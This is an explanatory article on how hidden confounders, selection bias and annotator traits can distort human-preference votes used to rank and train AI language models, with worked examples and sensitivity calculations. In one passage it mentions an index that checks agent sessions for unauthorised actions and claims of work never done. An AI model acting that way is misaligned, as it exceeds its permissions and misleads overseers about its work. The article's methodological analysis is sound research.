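# Hidden confounders in preference data, and how strong they must be to reverse a comparison of AI models

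## From votes on answers to a claim about alignment

Preference data are records of human judgements about which of two AI answers is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these records to train and compare their models. When people prefer one model's answers to another's, developers and commentators often describe the winner as better aligned, meaning that its behaviour comes closer to what people want from it. That description can be wrong, and counting the votes won't show why. Who the judges were, which questions they asked and how the screen showed the answers can all affect a vote, and most data sets omit much of this information. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor linked both to which model produced an answer and to how people judge it. Epidemiologists have worked out how strong such a factor must be to overturn a finding about a drug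 or a habit, and the same calculations apply, with some adaptation, to votes on AI answers.

### From prompt to vote

A preference label, or vote, records which of two answers to a prompt an annotator preferred. The prompt is the text a person sends to a model, and the answers come from two models or from one model answering twice. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) represent each vote as four items: the prompt, the two answers, and a label that equals 1 if the annotator preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second.

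Some annotators are paid to compare answers. A developer or contractor hires them, usually supplies both the prompts and the answers, and gives them written instructions on what makes an answer good. OpenAI used roughly this method in 2022 to compare its InstructGPT models with the older GPT-3. The annotators may be crowdworkers or experts in some field, and Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) note in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* that an automated judge can also take their place. The developer knows whom it hired and can ask several people about the same pair of answers, but a fairly small group working from one set of instructions then decides what "better" means.

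An arena is a public website that takes votes from anyone. The best known opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and now belongs to a company called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes its main mode. A visitor writes a prompt, and the platform draws two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* confirms that votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking. Arena reported more than 82 million votes across all its products in June 2026, and its ranking of text models on 22 November 2026 drew on 9,241,799 votes for 427 models.

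An arena thus gets variety, volume and prompts that somebody wanted answered. It gives up mostly control and knowledge of the annotators. Visitors choose their own prompts, and nobody tells them what to reward. The public log that Chen and colleagues analysed contains the two models, the vote, the time, the prompt's language, the length of the answers and a few tags for difficulty. It identifies voters only by a code derived from a network address and doesn't include their age, profession or reason for asking.

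The votes can then be used to rank models, to train a reward model, or both. A reward model predicts which answer people would prefer and scores another model's answers during that model's training. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company shares some of its visitors' feedback with model developers. In October 2026, Arena also described training image generators on 5 million of its own votes. A distortion in the votes can therefore affect the next model as well as the ranking.

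### Win rates, odds and ratings

The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of decisive votes that a model wins against a stated opponent. It excludes ties and "both are bad" votes, which are not rare. Among the 1,260,967 votes that Chen and colleagues studied, all on pairs of unchanged models, "both are bad" averaged 17.1%. A win rate of 60% is compatible with two good answers or two poor ones.

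Statisticians usually work with odds, the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss. A win rate of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each model one score and makes the natural logarithm of the odds equal to the difference of two scores:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{1-P(A \text{ beats } B)} = s_A - s_B$$

The same statement, solved for the probability, is

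$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Because score differences add, odds multiply. Suppose A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 1.5 to 1. The formula implies that A beats C at odds of 3 to 1, a win rate of 75%, even if no annotator ever compared A with C. An arena with hundreds of models depends on this inference because it cannot collect many votes on every pair. But the inference assumes that odds multiply in this way, and people's preferences may not fit that assumption. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of single scores can reproduce their votes. Frauen and colleagues treat such cycles as one way the formula can produce a biased ranking.

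Public rankings usually stretch the scores onto a scale borrowed from chess, the Elo scale, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If R is a rating on that scale,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

On the chess convention, a gap of 100 points gives odds of 10 to the power 0.25, about 1.78, and so a win rate of about 64%. Multiplying the natural-log scores above by 400 would also give a "400-point scale", but a 100-point gap on that scale would mean a win rate of only about 56%. Arena describes its ratings as "Elo-like", and on the chess convention the gaps at the top of its table are small. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking on 22 November 2026 with 1,527 points. Its lead was 7 points over the runner-up, a win rate of 51%, and 26 points over the model in tenth place, a win rate of about 54%.

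A reward model uses the same formula to score answers instead of models. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the difference between two answers' scores gives the predicted probability that an annotator prefers one to the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the votes in the data as probable as possible. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that adding the same amount to both scores, even an amount that varies by prompt, leaves every predicted vote unchanged because it cancels in the difference. Pairwise votes can therefore determine only differences between scores, so at best they support the claim that A is more aligned than B, not that A is aligned.

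Chance is the easiest source of error to deal with. If two models are equally good, 1,000 decisive votes between them will usually give a win rate within about 3 percentage points of 50%, and 10,000 votes will give one within about 1 point. Rankings report this uncertainty. In a worked example from 2025, LMArena's *Arena-Rank* put Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,124 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6.5 points on either side. That interval accounts for chance variation in which votes arrived, but not for a bias that all the votes share. Collecting more votes does not remove such a bias. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about an automated judge that favours long answers, where judging more examples only makes the biased estimate more precise.

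### The vote that nobody cast

Saying that the models caused the difference in votes makes a claim about an unobserved vote, the one that the same annotator would have cast had the other model answered. Statisticians use the term "potential outcomes" for the results that each alternative would have produced, which here are the observed vote and the unobserved one.

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes a simple design. Models A and B each answer a person's prompt, but the person sees and rates only one answer, chosen at random. The rating that person would have given the other answer is missing and can't be recovered. This matters less in a large group, because chance alone determines who sees which model's answer, so each model's average rating estimates the average it would have received if everyone had rated it.

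Preference data are missing some potential outcomes, even though annotators see two answers side by side. A Bradley-Terry ranking compares models A and B partly through other models. When one annotator has judged A against C and another has judged B against C, the ranking relies on a guess about how the first annotator would have voted with B in A's place. Even when an annotator compares A and B directly, the data contain only one vote, for one prompt and one left-right order. The vote the annotator would have cast with the sides swapped is also an unobserved potential outcome.

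Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list three conditions under which the observed share of votes equals the share that the potential outcomes would give. First, the recorded vote must be the one the annotator would give for that prompt and those answers. Second, the assignment of prompts and answers to annotators must be unrelated to how the annotators would vote. Third, every combination must have had some chance of appearing. They single out the second condition as fragile wherever people write their own prompts, as they do on an arena, because the person whose prompt shapes the answers also judges them.

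Random assignment supports part of the inference from votes to alignment. In ordinary use, people pick their own model. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it, and then rates the result generously. Assigning models at random removes this link between a reader's taste and the model they use. Arena explicitly adopted this reasoning for its ranking of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It draws a model at random for each session, measures outcomes such as whether the user marks the task a success, and defines a model's effect through potential outcomes, without using pairwise votes.

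Jin and Syrgkanis also specify the population that such an average covers. Their "marginal model value" is how well a model would perform if the full target population used it. The target population is the set of people and prompts that a claim is meant to cover. A claim such as "A beats B" has no definite content unless we specify this population, which might be visitors to one website in November or everybody who will ever use either model.

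### Four premises

The step from "annotators preferred A's answers" to "A is more aligned than B" needs four premises:

1. Nothing but the models differed systematically between the things compared.
2. The votes kept for analysis represent the votes cast.
3. The annotators and prompts stand for the target population.
4. The preferred answer is the better-aligned one.

Premise 1 alone implies only that the models explain the difference in the recorded votes. Premise 2 extends that result to the missing votes, and premise 3 extends it to people who never voted. Premise 4 links preference to alignment. A flawless experiment could establish premise 1 without supporting the other three.

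Arena's design gives premise 1 a good deal of support, because the platform draws the models and hides their names. The draw is not uniform, however. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, allows new and leading models to appear more often, and the calculation reweights the votes so that the scores "remain unbiased" whatever the sampling probabilities. This is reasonable, but it corrects only for how often two models meet. The premise can fail even under a random draw. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for May 2026 records that, in battles inserted into ongoing chats, the answer on the left had an advantage, as did any model from the same organisation as the earlier turns. Arena could estimate both effects and add terms for them to the Bradley-Terry model because it had recorded the side and the organisation.

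The same battles bear on premise 2. Visitors could skip the vote, and Arena does not use the skipped battles. If people skip at random, this only makes the estimates less precise. The premise fails if they skip difficult or long examples more often than others, which the survey of causal methods by Frauen and colleagues warns can distort rankings. Whole sets of votes can also remain unpublished. Arena's policy lets developers test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and receive a private report once each has at least 1,000 votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised undisclosed testing and selective reporting of scores on the platform.

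Premise 3 depends on who votes and what they ask. Arena describes its participants as a global community of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, and tells them that more votes make the ranking more representative. More votes make it more precise, but they make it more representative only if the new voters resemble the people so far left out. The mix of prompts behind a ranking can also change, as it did when the inserted battles brought in longer and harder queries and more coding. In an invented example where the premise fails, A wins 60% of votes on coding prompts and 45% on all others. A sample with 80% coding prompts puts A ahead with 57% of votes, but a population with 20% coding prompts would put A behind with 48%.

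Premise 4 differs from the others because it does not depend on how votes are sampled. People can vote only on what they notice, so the premise fails when a long answer full of factual claims seems comprehensive and wins the vote even though some of them are false. In July 2026 Arena, the largest collector of preference votes, introduced a separate check of factual claims because votes may miss errors. It found preference and factuality "largely orthogonal", with a weak positive correlation. Three months later it launched an Alignment Index, which scores models on records of 90,000 agent sessions rather than votes and looks for failures such as unauthorised actions and claims of work never done.

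### How strong a failure must be

Hardly any real data set satisfies all four premises exactly, so critics can always name a factor that the data omit, even if nobody has shown that it matters. To address this, researchers can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a failure of a premise would have to be to change the conclusion. Readers can then compare that strength with biases measured elsewhere. These tools are well established in epidemiology, but in the same survey, Frauen and colleagues judge that how to adapt them to the evaluation of language models "remains largely open".

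As a simplified example, suppose that A and B are compared in 1,000 decisive votes, and that some of A's wins are mistakes that should have gone to B, with no mistakes the other way. If A leads by 100 rating points, it has about 640 wins, and 140 of them, or 22%, would have to be mistakes to erase the lead. If A leads by 7 points, it has about 510 wins, and 10 mistakes, or 2%, would be enough. A bias that wrongly gave A 5% of its wins would therefore reverse the 7-point lead but not the 100-point lead.

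## What makes a hidden factor a confounder

A ranking can come out wrong even when every annotator votes sincerely and nobody records a vote incorrectly. Suppose two teams test models A and B separately, each with 1,000 decisive votes on its own model against the same reference model. The reference gives short, careful answers, while A and B both give fuller answers with more small slips. Some annotators are lenient about slips and some are strict, and neither team records which are which. The numbers are invented:

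| | Votes on A | A's wins | Votes on B | B's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient annotators | 800 | 640 (80%) | 200 | 170 (85%) |
| Strict annotators | 200 | 80 (40%) | 800 | 360 (45%) |
| All annotators | 1,000 | 720 (72%) | 1,000 | 530 (53%) |
| With equal mixes | | 60% | | 65% |

B scores 5 points higher than A among both lenient and strict annotators, but A scores 72% overall and B 53%. The ranking reverses because A's team drew 80% of its votes from lenient annotators and B's team only 20%.

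This reversal can't be detected from the two recorded totals. Chance would move the 19-point gap by only about 4 points either way. A Bradley-Terry ranking fitted to the totals would put A about 143 points ahead on the Elo scale, but with equal mixes it would put B about 37 points ahead. A smaller difference between the mixes could also reverse the comparison. If p and q are the lenient shares in the two studies, A scores 40 + 40p per cent and B scores 45 + 40q, so A comes out ahead whenever p exceeds q by more than 0.125, as it would with lenient shares of 57% and 43%.

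### Confounders, effect modifiers, selection bias and differential error

Write M for the model under test and L(m) for the vote that an annotator would cast if model m had answered. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the Definition of a Confounder*, give the standard condition for the absence of confounding, given a set of factors S:

$$L(m) \perp M \mid S$$

The condition means that, among cases with the same values of S, knowing which model answered doesn't help predict how the annotator would have voted on either model. In the example, the condition fails when S is empty, because the annotators who would have favoured either model mostly judged A, but it holds when S includes leniency.

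That condition defines confounding, but VanderWeele and Shpitser found no agreed definition of a confounder and compared six candidates. The traditional one requires only that a factor be associated with the exposure (here, the model) and, at a given exposure, with the outcome (the vote). The short definition of a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor linked both to the model and to the judgement, follows that tradition and works as a first test. But it also includes factors that cause no bias unless an analyst adjusts for them. Suppose a contractor's north office supplies the annotators for A and its south office those for B, with strict people equally common in both. The north office gives everybody a quality badge, while the south office gives one only to strict annotators, so the badge is linked to both the model and the votes. Comparing all the votes gives a fair result, but an analyst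 who "controls for quality" by keeping only badge holders introduces a bias, because A is then judged by a mix of annotators and B only by strict ones.

The definition that VanderWeele and Shpitser recommend excludes the badge. It defines a confounder as a factor, settled before the exposure, that belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. A set S is minimal sufficient if it satisfies the condition above and no smaller subset of S does. Leniency forms such a set on its own. The badge belongs to none, because in its case the empty set already suffices. The requirement that a confounder be settled before the exposure also rules out mediators such as the length of an answer, which the model produces.

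An effect modifier can change the size or direction of the difference between two models even in a fair comparison. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on HUMAINE, a project in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models in blind conversations. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Younger and older people's rankings can differ and both be right, because they describe the preferences of different people.

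In the invented example, leniency doesn't modify B's lead over A in win rates, which is 5 points in both groups. It does modify the lead slightly in odds, since B's odds are 1.42 times A's among lenient annotators and 1.23 times among strict ones. But leniency strongly modifies how each model fares against the reference, which lenient annotators like less than A and strict ones like more. Jansen and Naci (2013), in *Is network meta-analysis as valid as standard pairwise meta-analysis?*, describe how such a modifier becomes a confounder in medicine, where researchers often compare two drugs through separate trials against a common third treatment. In their illustration, 30% of patients in one set of trials have severe disease, compared with 70% in the other. Severity changes how well each drug does against the common treatment, so the indirect comparison of the two drugs is biased, even though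 every trial assigned its patients at random.

Analysts often look for confounding by adjusting for a factor and checking whether the estimate changes, but VanderWeele and Shpitser note that odds ratios can change without any confounding. Suppose B's odds were exactly 1.5 times A's in both groups, with B scoring 86% to A's 80% in one and 50% to A's 40% in the other. If each study drew half its data from each group, the pooled scores would be 68% for B and 60% for A, and B's odds would be only 1.41 times A's. Bradley-Terry scores are log-odds, so an adjusted ranking can differ from a raw one even without confounding.

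Selection bias arises when the votes kept for analysis differ from those left out. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) traces many examples from epidemiology to one structure, in which researchers restrict the analysis by something influenced by both the exposure and the outcome, or by their causes. Suppose A and B would each win 500 of 1,000 votes if all were cast, but visitors cast only 80% of the votes for A and 60% of those for B, perhaps because B tends to win on hard prompts that take effort to judge. A would then have 400 recorded wins and B 300, so A would appear to win 57% of the time.

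A sample can also mislead without that structure. According to *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies*, an effect modifier only has to influence what gets into the sample, as when coding prompts are overrepresented. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* distinguishes the two failures, since an estimate may be wrong only for the wider population or wrong even for the sample itself.

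Differential error concerns votes that don't match the judgement they should record, for example because of misclicks or misread instructions. Errors that affect both models equally pull a win rate towards 50% but can't move it past 50% as long as fewer than half the votes flip. If one vote in ten flips at random, a true win rate of 60% appears as 58%. But if a fifth of B's wins are recorded as wins for A, and none of A's wins are recorded as wins for B, a model A that really wins 45% of the votes appears to win 56%. An annotator who votes for jargon because they sincerely like it makes no error in this sense.

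### The identifying assumptions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar put their three conditions for reading votes causally into symbols. Let X be the prompt, Y and Y′ the two answers, and L the recorded label. L(x; y, y′) is the label that an annotator would give to a particular prompt x with answers y and y′. The conditions are:

- Consistency: L = L(X; Y, Y′). The label fits the texts actually shown.
- Unconfoundedness: L(x; y, y′) ⊥ (X, Y, Y′) for all texts. The texts shown are unrelated to the annotator's tastes.
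- Positivity: 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1 for all texts. Every combination was possible and none was certain.

Together they make the observed and potential averages equal:

$$E[L(x;y,y')] = E[L \mid X=x,\,Y=y,\,Y'=y']$$

When the exposure is a model rather than a text, consistency fails if one name covers several things, as when a developer updates a model without renaming it. The notation also requires that one case's exposure not affect another case's outcome, which VanderWeele and Shpitser state as an explicit assumption. An annotator who votes many times in a row may violate it, because reading an excellent answer may lead them to judge the next pair more harshly.

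Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate unconfoundedness with medical experts on a platform where people write their own prompts. Experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than untrained users do. Jargon therefore wins, but mostly in votes cast by people who enjoy it. A reward model trained on those votes may then favour jargon in answers to everyone else.

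The exposure in this example is the prompt together with its two answers, not the model that wrote them. Expertise influences both the texts that annotators see and how they vote, so it confounds any estimate of whether jargon pleases people. It does not confound the comparison of A and B if the platform draws the models at random, because an expert is as likely as anyone else to draw A. The same unrecorded trait can therefore be a confounder for a reward model and only an effect modifier for a ranking.

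If the platform recorded expertise, an analyst could apply the assumptions to experts and untrained users separately. Positivity would then have to hold within each group, so some untrained users would need to have judged specialist prompts.

Positivity can't hold literally for text, because nobody can show annotators every possible answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore work with the features of texts that drive votes, such as truthfulness or conciseness, and require only that every combination of features could appear. They tested the effect of rare combinations on UltraFeedback, a public collection of scored answers, with labels generated from a rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. When the two scores had a correlation of 0.6 in training, the reward model predicted 67.8% of labels correctly on new examples of the same kind,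 but 59.7% on examples where the correlation was negative. When the training scores were uncorrelated, the same shift lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points instead of 8. The correlation across the whole collection is 0.63, close to the 0.6 used in the harder condition.

### Cases that test the definition

In a blind comparison, one annotator reads A's and B's answers to the same prompt. No trait of the annotator can confound the comparison, because the same person, equally lenient or tired, judges both answers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, apply the same reasoning to topics on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The topic alone can't predict the winner, because both models answer the same prompt. Traits and topics can still modify the result, which matters when generalising to other voters and prompts. A blind comparison can be confounded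 only by something that differs between the two answers but doesn't belong to the models, such as screen position when one model appears on the left more often.

This protection applies only to votes that compare A and B directly. Lenient and strict annotators can still bias the comparison through votes that pit A or B against other models.

Now suppose that A's study ran in March and B's in September. The month is linked to the model by design, and it is linked to the votes if people's expectations rose over the summer or if different people voted. The month doesn't influence votes itself but stands in for these changes in the voters. VanderWeele and Shpitser would call it a "surrogate confounder" if adjusting for it reduced the bias without eliminating it. Nobody can adjust for it in this design, because no month contains votes on both models, which violates positivity.

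Direct votes between A and B could expose the problem. Jansen and Naci describe comparing direct with indirect estimates wherever both exist. In the running example, the two studies together imply that A would beat B in about 70% of votes, so if B won a head-to-head test, that would show something was wrong. Statistical resampling is a weaker check. Zilinskas and colleagues resampled their votes by calendar week to allow for changes in models and users. They estimated that a given increase in bold text raised the odds of winning by 19.0%. Resampling widened the interval around that estimate from 16.0–22.4% to 15.2–23.6%, but left the estimate, and any bias in it, unchanged.

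Adaptive pairing makes the opponent a confounder of raw win rates. HUMAINE used an algorithm that favours matches with an uncertain outcome, and *Inclusion Arena* (2025), which gathers votes inside working apps, favours opponents with similar ratings. Strong models then meet strong opponents, so their raw win rates understate their strength. Because the opponent is recorded, the Bradley-Terry model adjusts for it, as far as the model's formula fits people's preferences.

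Unrecorded reasons for a pairing are harder to deal with. Frauen and colleagues' nonparametric ranking method lets the chance that a pair receives a vote depend on the prompt. They assume that, for a given prompt, this chance doesn't depend on which answer the annotator would prefer, and that every pair has some chance of a vote. An annotator's traits can also affect which pairs they judge. HUMAINE ran a separate tournament for each of 22 demographic groups, so older and younger participants could judge different selections of pairs, and age could then confound the indirect comparisons in the pooled votes. Petrova and colleagues had recorded age, ethnicity and politics and included all three in their ranking model, but an arena can't do this for traits it never asked about.

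On Compar:IA, pairs of models that users choose themselves supply 19% of decisive votes, and random pairs supply 72%. A user who picks a French model and an American one may care which wins, and can more easily guess which model wrote which answer. This loyalty can be a confounder across pairs, because different sorts of users end up judging different models. It is not a confounder within a pair, since one person judges both answers, but it can cause differential error if the vote is supposed to record the quality of the answers and instead reflects the models' names. When Zilinskas and colleagues repeated their formatting analysis on random pairs alone, the figure for bold text was 20.2% instead of 19.0%. That is reassuring about bold text, but it doesn't test whether self-chosen pairs move particular models up or down the ranking.

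Thumbs-up buttons in live products combine most of these problems. The user sees one answer, from a model chosen by the user or by software. Frauen and colleagues' survey of causal methods gives the example of a router, a program that decides which model handles each prompt. If it sends the harder prompts to the larger model, that model's ratings fall for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) describes a similar problem among readers. People who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful texts and to rate them well, so a model trained on the ratings may learn that such texts please people. Assigning texts to readers at random removes this link, provided the assigned texts overlap with those the model will write. Many users never press the button, which adds a risk of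 selection bias.

### What randomisation secures

Random assignment is valuable because it deals with factors that nobody has thought of. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, explain that it makes groups comparable on average in every respect, recorded or not. But this applies only to the thing that researchers assign at random, and preference studies have several candidates:

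| Randomised element | Problem removed | Problems left |
|---|---|---|
| Which models answer a prompt | Confounding by users' choice of model or by a router | Skipped votes; voters unlike the target population |
| Which study an annotator joins | Different mixes of annotators, as in the running example | Different prompts or months in the two studies |
| Which prompts an annotator judges | Confounding of a reward model by annotators' own aims | Differences in taste between annotators |
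| Which side an answer appears on | Confounding by an advantage for left or right | Recognition of a model by its style |
| Which people and prompts enter the sample | A sample unlike the target population | People who decline; any confounding in how models are assigned |

Bashir and colleagues list missing data, drop-out related to the outcome and lack of blinding among the problems that randomisation does not solve in clinical trials, and all three have counterparts on an arena.

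Random assignment balances groups only on average, and how closely they match in a single comparison depends on the number of annotators, not just the number of votes. Suppose the two teams in the running example had pooled their annotators, half of them lenient, and divided them at random. With 1,000 annotators per study casting one vote each, the lenient shares would usually differ by less than 5 percentage points, far short of the 12.5 needed to hide B's lead. With 20 annotators per study casting 50 votes each, which also yields 1,000 votes per model, the shares would differ by more than 12.5 points in A's favour about one time in five. Compar:IA's public data contain no user identifier, so Zilinskas and colleagues could not test how strongly votes from the same person depend on one another.

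### Loose uses of the word

Papers on preference data call almost all of these things confounders. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the term "rater state confound" when a vote reflects the annotator's condition, such as prolonged stress, instead of a stable judgement about the answers. In a blind comparison, stress has no link to which model answered, so it can't confound the difference between A and B. Their worry is still reasonable, because if stress shifts most annotators' preferences in the same direction, the result may not hold for relaxed users. That makes stress an effect modifier, or a source of error if the vote should record a stable judgement.

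Frauen and colleagues call the prompt "the confounder" in model evaluation generally, but the prompt is a confounder only where the choice of model depends on it. Petrova and colleagues warn that letting people hold a separate conversation with each model would "confound preference judgments", because a short reply and a long tutorial lead to different follow-up questions. But the models' own replies cause the conversations to diverge, so the divergence is a mediator rather than a confounder.

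Methodologists rarely define "confounder". According to VanderWeele and Shpitser, the term "confounding" is used in the formal literature, while "confounder" is used informally. A loose definition does little harm in a general warning about bias, but it matters when someone calculates how strong a confounder must be to overturn a result. A factor with no link to the model can't confound a comparison of models A and B, however strongly it influences the votes.

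## Unrecorded traits and states of annotators

Annotators' traits can't confound a blind comparison, but the result still depends on the mix of annotators. Suppose, hypothetically, that A beats B in 62% of votes by lay annotators and 35% of votes by experts, and nobody recorded who was an expert. In a sample of 80% lay annotators, A wins 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 35% = 56.6% of votes. In a target population with only 30% lay people, A would win 43.1%.

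If w_L and w_E are A's win rates among lay people and experts, the two models draw level when the lay share is

$$p^* = \frac{50\% - w_E}{w_L - w_E} = \frac{50 - 35}{62 - 35} \approx 55.6\%$$

A leads B only in populations that are more than 55.6% lay. Calculating this break-even share is a simple sensitivity analysis. An analyst with no record of the annotators' expertise can still ask whether the target population might fall below it, but has to guess the two win rates. A reversal also requires the two groups to prefer different models. If A had won 52% among experts, no mix of the two groups would put B ahead.

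Traits such as expertise, age and nationality stay much the same in a person throughout a study, while states such as tiredness and distress come and go. An annotator's standard, meaning how good an answer must be before they accept it, can drift over months, and this can happen to nearly everybody at once. A more representative sample helps with traits, but not with a standard that is rising across the whole population.

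### How far traits move a ranking

The 27-point gap in the example is far larger than the gap between crowdworkers and experts measured in *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026). The paper used MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons among six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. In the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Most of these reversals cancelled out, so switching from one group to the other moved the models' overall win rates by at most 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9, and left their ranking unchanged. With roughly 3,500 comparisons per model, chance alone would produce a spread of about 1 point, so expertise accounts for only part of these shifts.

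Shifts of this size matter when two models are close. Near an even split, 1.9 percentage points of win rate equal about 13 points on the Elo scale, more than the 7-point lead at the top of Arena's text ranking in November 2026. Jha calculates that if models were spread evenly over the same range, the probability that changing the annotators would displace at least one of them would be 28% for six models, 86% for ten and over 99.9% for twenty. This assumes the shifts are independent across models and normally distributed, and six models are too few to test these assumptions well.

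Age had a visible effect in HUMAINE, where it moved a model's rank by 2.8 places on average. Petrova and colleagues give the example of Mistral's Magistral Medium, which came first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Older people also called more ties, 12.5% against 9.7% in the youngest group. Ranks exaggerate such differences somewhat, because many of the lower-placed models were statistically indistinguishable and a small change in votes can move a model several places. Chance adds to the shifts on every demographic axis, so the fact that age shifted ranks more than ethnicity or politics did is better evidence of an age effect than the 2.8 places alone.

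The annotators in HUMAINE chose their own topics, so part of the age difference may come from what older and younger people ask. The same problem applies to profession. Scale Labs, part of a company that sells data labelling, reports that software engineers and non-experts prefer different families of models for coding. It also reports that engineers ask about infrastructure and security while non-experts ask more about AI models and data tools, so either different tastes or different questions would produce that result.

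An earlier data set, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), went further in separating the effects of people and topics. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries rated answers from 21 models. To limit the influence of topics, the researchers compared rankings on a subset with equal numbers of open, value-laden and controversial conversations. Even so, one model dropped seven places among participants in Asia and another gained seven in Africa. People also disagreed about answers to nearly identical prompts, such as whether God exists, so topics can't account for all of the variation.

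In an experiment with PRISM's data, which covers models now long out of date, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew groups from the US sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the whole sample less well than those picked by groups of 100 drawn from everybody. Groups of 100 white participants picked models that suited the whole sample slightly better but non-white participants worse, so a population's average can improve while a minority loses. No model came close to pleasing everyone, and even the most popular was chosen only 45% of the time when shown beside three others.

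HUMAINE comes from Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants and supplied the ones in the study. Prolific has a commercial interest in the conclusion that the choice of participants matters. PRISM supports the same conclusion and came mainly from university researchers, but it also recruited through Prolific, so both studies describe people who do paid tasks online.

### Weak predictors, real group differences

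Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (June 2026) covers a later run with 51 models and reports that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. That figure measures only how well demographic groups predicted how much people wrote in their optional comments, so it does not by itself overturn the earlier finding on age. For how people reached their verdicts, the report gives a different statistic, a Cramér's V of about 0.05, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

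Even if age explained only 1% of the variance in votes, it could reverse a ranking. If two age groups are equally large and model A wins 55% of votes in one and 45% in the other, votes are evenly split overall and their variance is 0.25. The variance between the groups is 0.05², or 0.0025, which is 1% of the total. Guessing each vote from the voter's age would be right only 55% of the time, yet A is about 35 Elo points ahead in one group and 35 behind in the other. Averaging over thousands of people removes most of the individual variation but leaves the difference between the groups. Prolific reports such a difference between countries, with DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranking three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, and Claude Opus and GPT chat models doing better in the UK by a similar margin.

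The report puts more weight on judging styles. Participants compared each pair of models on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust, and named an overall winner. Prolific sorted the votes into styles by how well the four ratings matched the overall choice. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the ratings agreed with that choice. In 41%, some ratings agreed with it and the rest were ties, and in 17%, at least one rating went against it. Within the most frequently compared pairs of models, a model's share of wins differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between finer versions of these styles.

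Prolific computed the styles from the ratings, so that swing is not the effect of a trait annotators had beforehand. Suppose model A writes better, model B reasons better, and all annotators are alike, each caring about writing on some days and reasoning on others. A wins the votes decided by writing, and B wins those decided by reasoning. Sorting the votes by which quality decided them would then show a swing of 100 points between two "styles", although the annotators don't differ. Prolific acknowledges that its styles describe judgements rather than predict them.

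People are somewhat consistent in style. Among 9,681 participants with at least two comparisons, a person who had shown a style once was on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again. Testing whether this affects which model wins would require classifying people by their earlier votes and then predicting their later ones. In the report's closest attempts, giving an automated judge a person's past reasoning changed its accuracy in predicting the winner by only about one percentage point. A person's history was more useful for predicting whether they would name a winner or call a tie, raising a standard measure of prediction (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70. Decisiveness therefore looks like a trait, but there is little evidence of a stable style that favours particular models.

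### Temporary states

Prolific's best predictors of which answer a person would choose were right about 66% of the time. The errors might reflect lasting tastes that nobody has measured, or the same people might choose differently on another day. Separating these explanations requires asking people the same question twice, which Prolific had not yet done. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test in which ten people repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Agreement was low where they had first called an answer only "slightly better", and the researchers kept only the "much better" choices for testing their models. Ten people are too few to show how common such instability is. But an arena vote doesn't record how strongly the voter felt, so a choice that might change within days counts as much as a firm one.

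Instability unrelated to the models only pulls a win rate towards 50%. A state can reverse a result if it pushes many annotators in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained distress does this by making annotators favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and validation. If a fraction f of votes comes from distressed annotators, and distress raises the chance of choosing the sympathetic answer by δ, the overall vote shifts by fδ. In one of their illustrations, 20% of votes shift by 15 points, which moves the total by 3 points, or about 21 Elo points near an even split. The shift would be near zero on unemotional prompts. If only a tenth of the prompts were emotional, the same numbers would move the overall result by 0.3 points.

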